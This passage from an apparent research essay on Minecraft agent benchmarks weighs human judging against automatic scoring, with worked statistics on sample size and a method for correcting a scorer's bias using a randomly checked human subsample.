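In 2023, Milani and colleagues proposed adding automatic evaluation to BASALT. It would give developers quick feedback and a first assessment, while people would still do the final evaluation. Today's models can probably follow a video much better than those available then.

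Zheng and colleagues object that BASALT's reliance on human ratings limits its scale. In a test with 30 samples, their automatic scoring was 8.1 times as cost-effective as human labelling and 4.8 times as fast. They also argue that a single model applies more consistent criteria than a crowd of judges. This holds as long as the model stays the same, but if a company changes or withdraws it, nobody can recreate the old scores. An open model avoids this problem, though in MCU's test the open models agreed with people less.

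The stronger argument for automatic scoring is that it makes more runs possible. EviCraft's main results on the Survival task come from 600 runs of one hour each. That many runs let Yi and colleagues change one thing at a time, such as what the tools can read, and still measure the effect. BASALT's judges, by comparison, saw about ten worlds per task.

Using more recordings can make up for some inaccuracy in scoring. If an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate in ten recordings has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, even with perfect judges. With 300 recordings, the standard deviation is about 3 points. A program that scores 300 recordings and overstates the success rate by five points would therefore usually give a better estimate than perfect judges who score ten. It would also rank agents correctly if it overrated them all by the same amount. But an automatic scorer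 may overrate one agent more than another, for example because one builds things that only look finished. More recordings would not fix that.

Researchers could combine automatic and human scoring in the final evaluation. Suppose a program or model judge scores 300 recordings and passes 60% of them. People then check 50 of those recordings, chosen at random. The automatic scorer passed 30 of the 50, but people pass only 25. The scorer's pass rate was ten percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the agent is 50%. The researchers would have to repeat the human check for each new agent, because the scorer may wrongly pass the next one more often.
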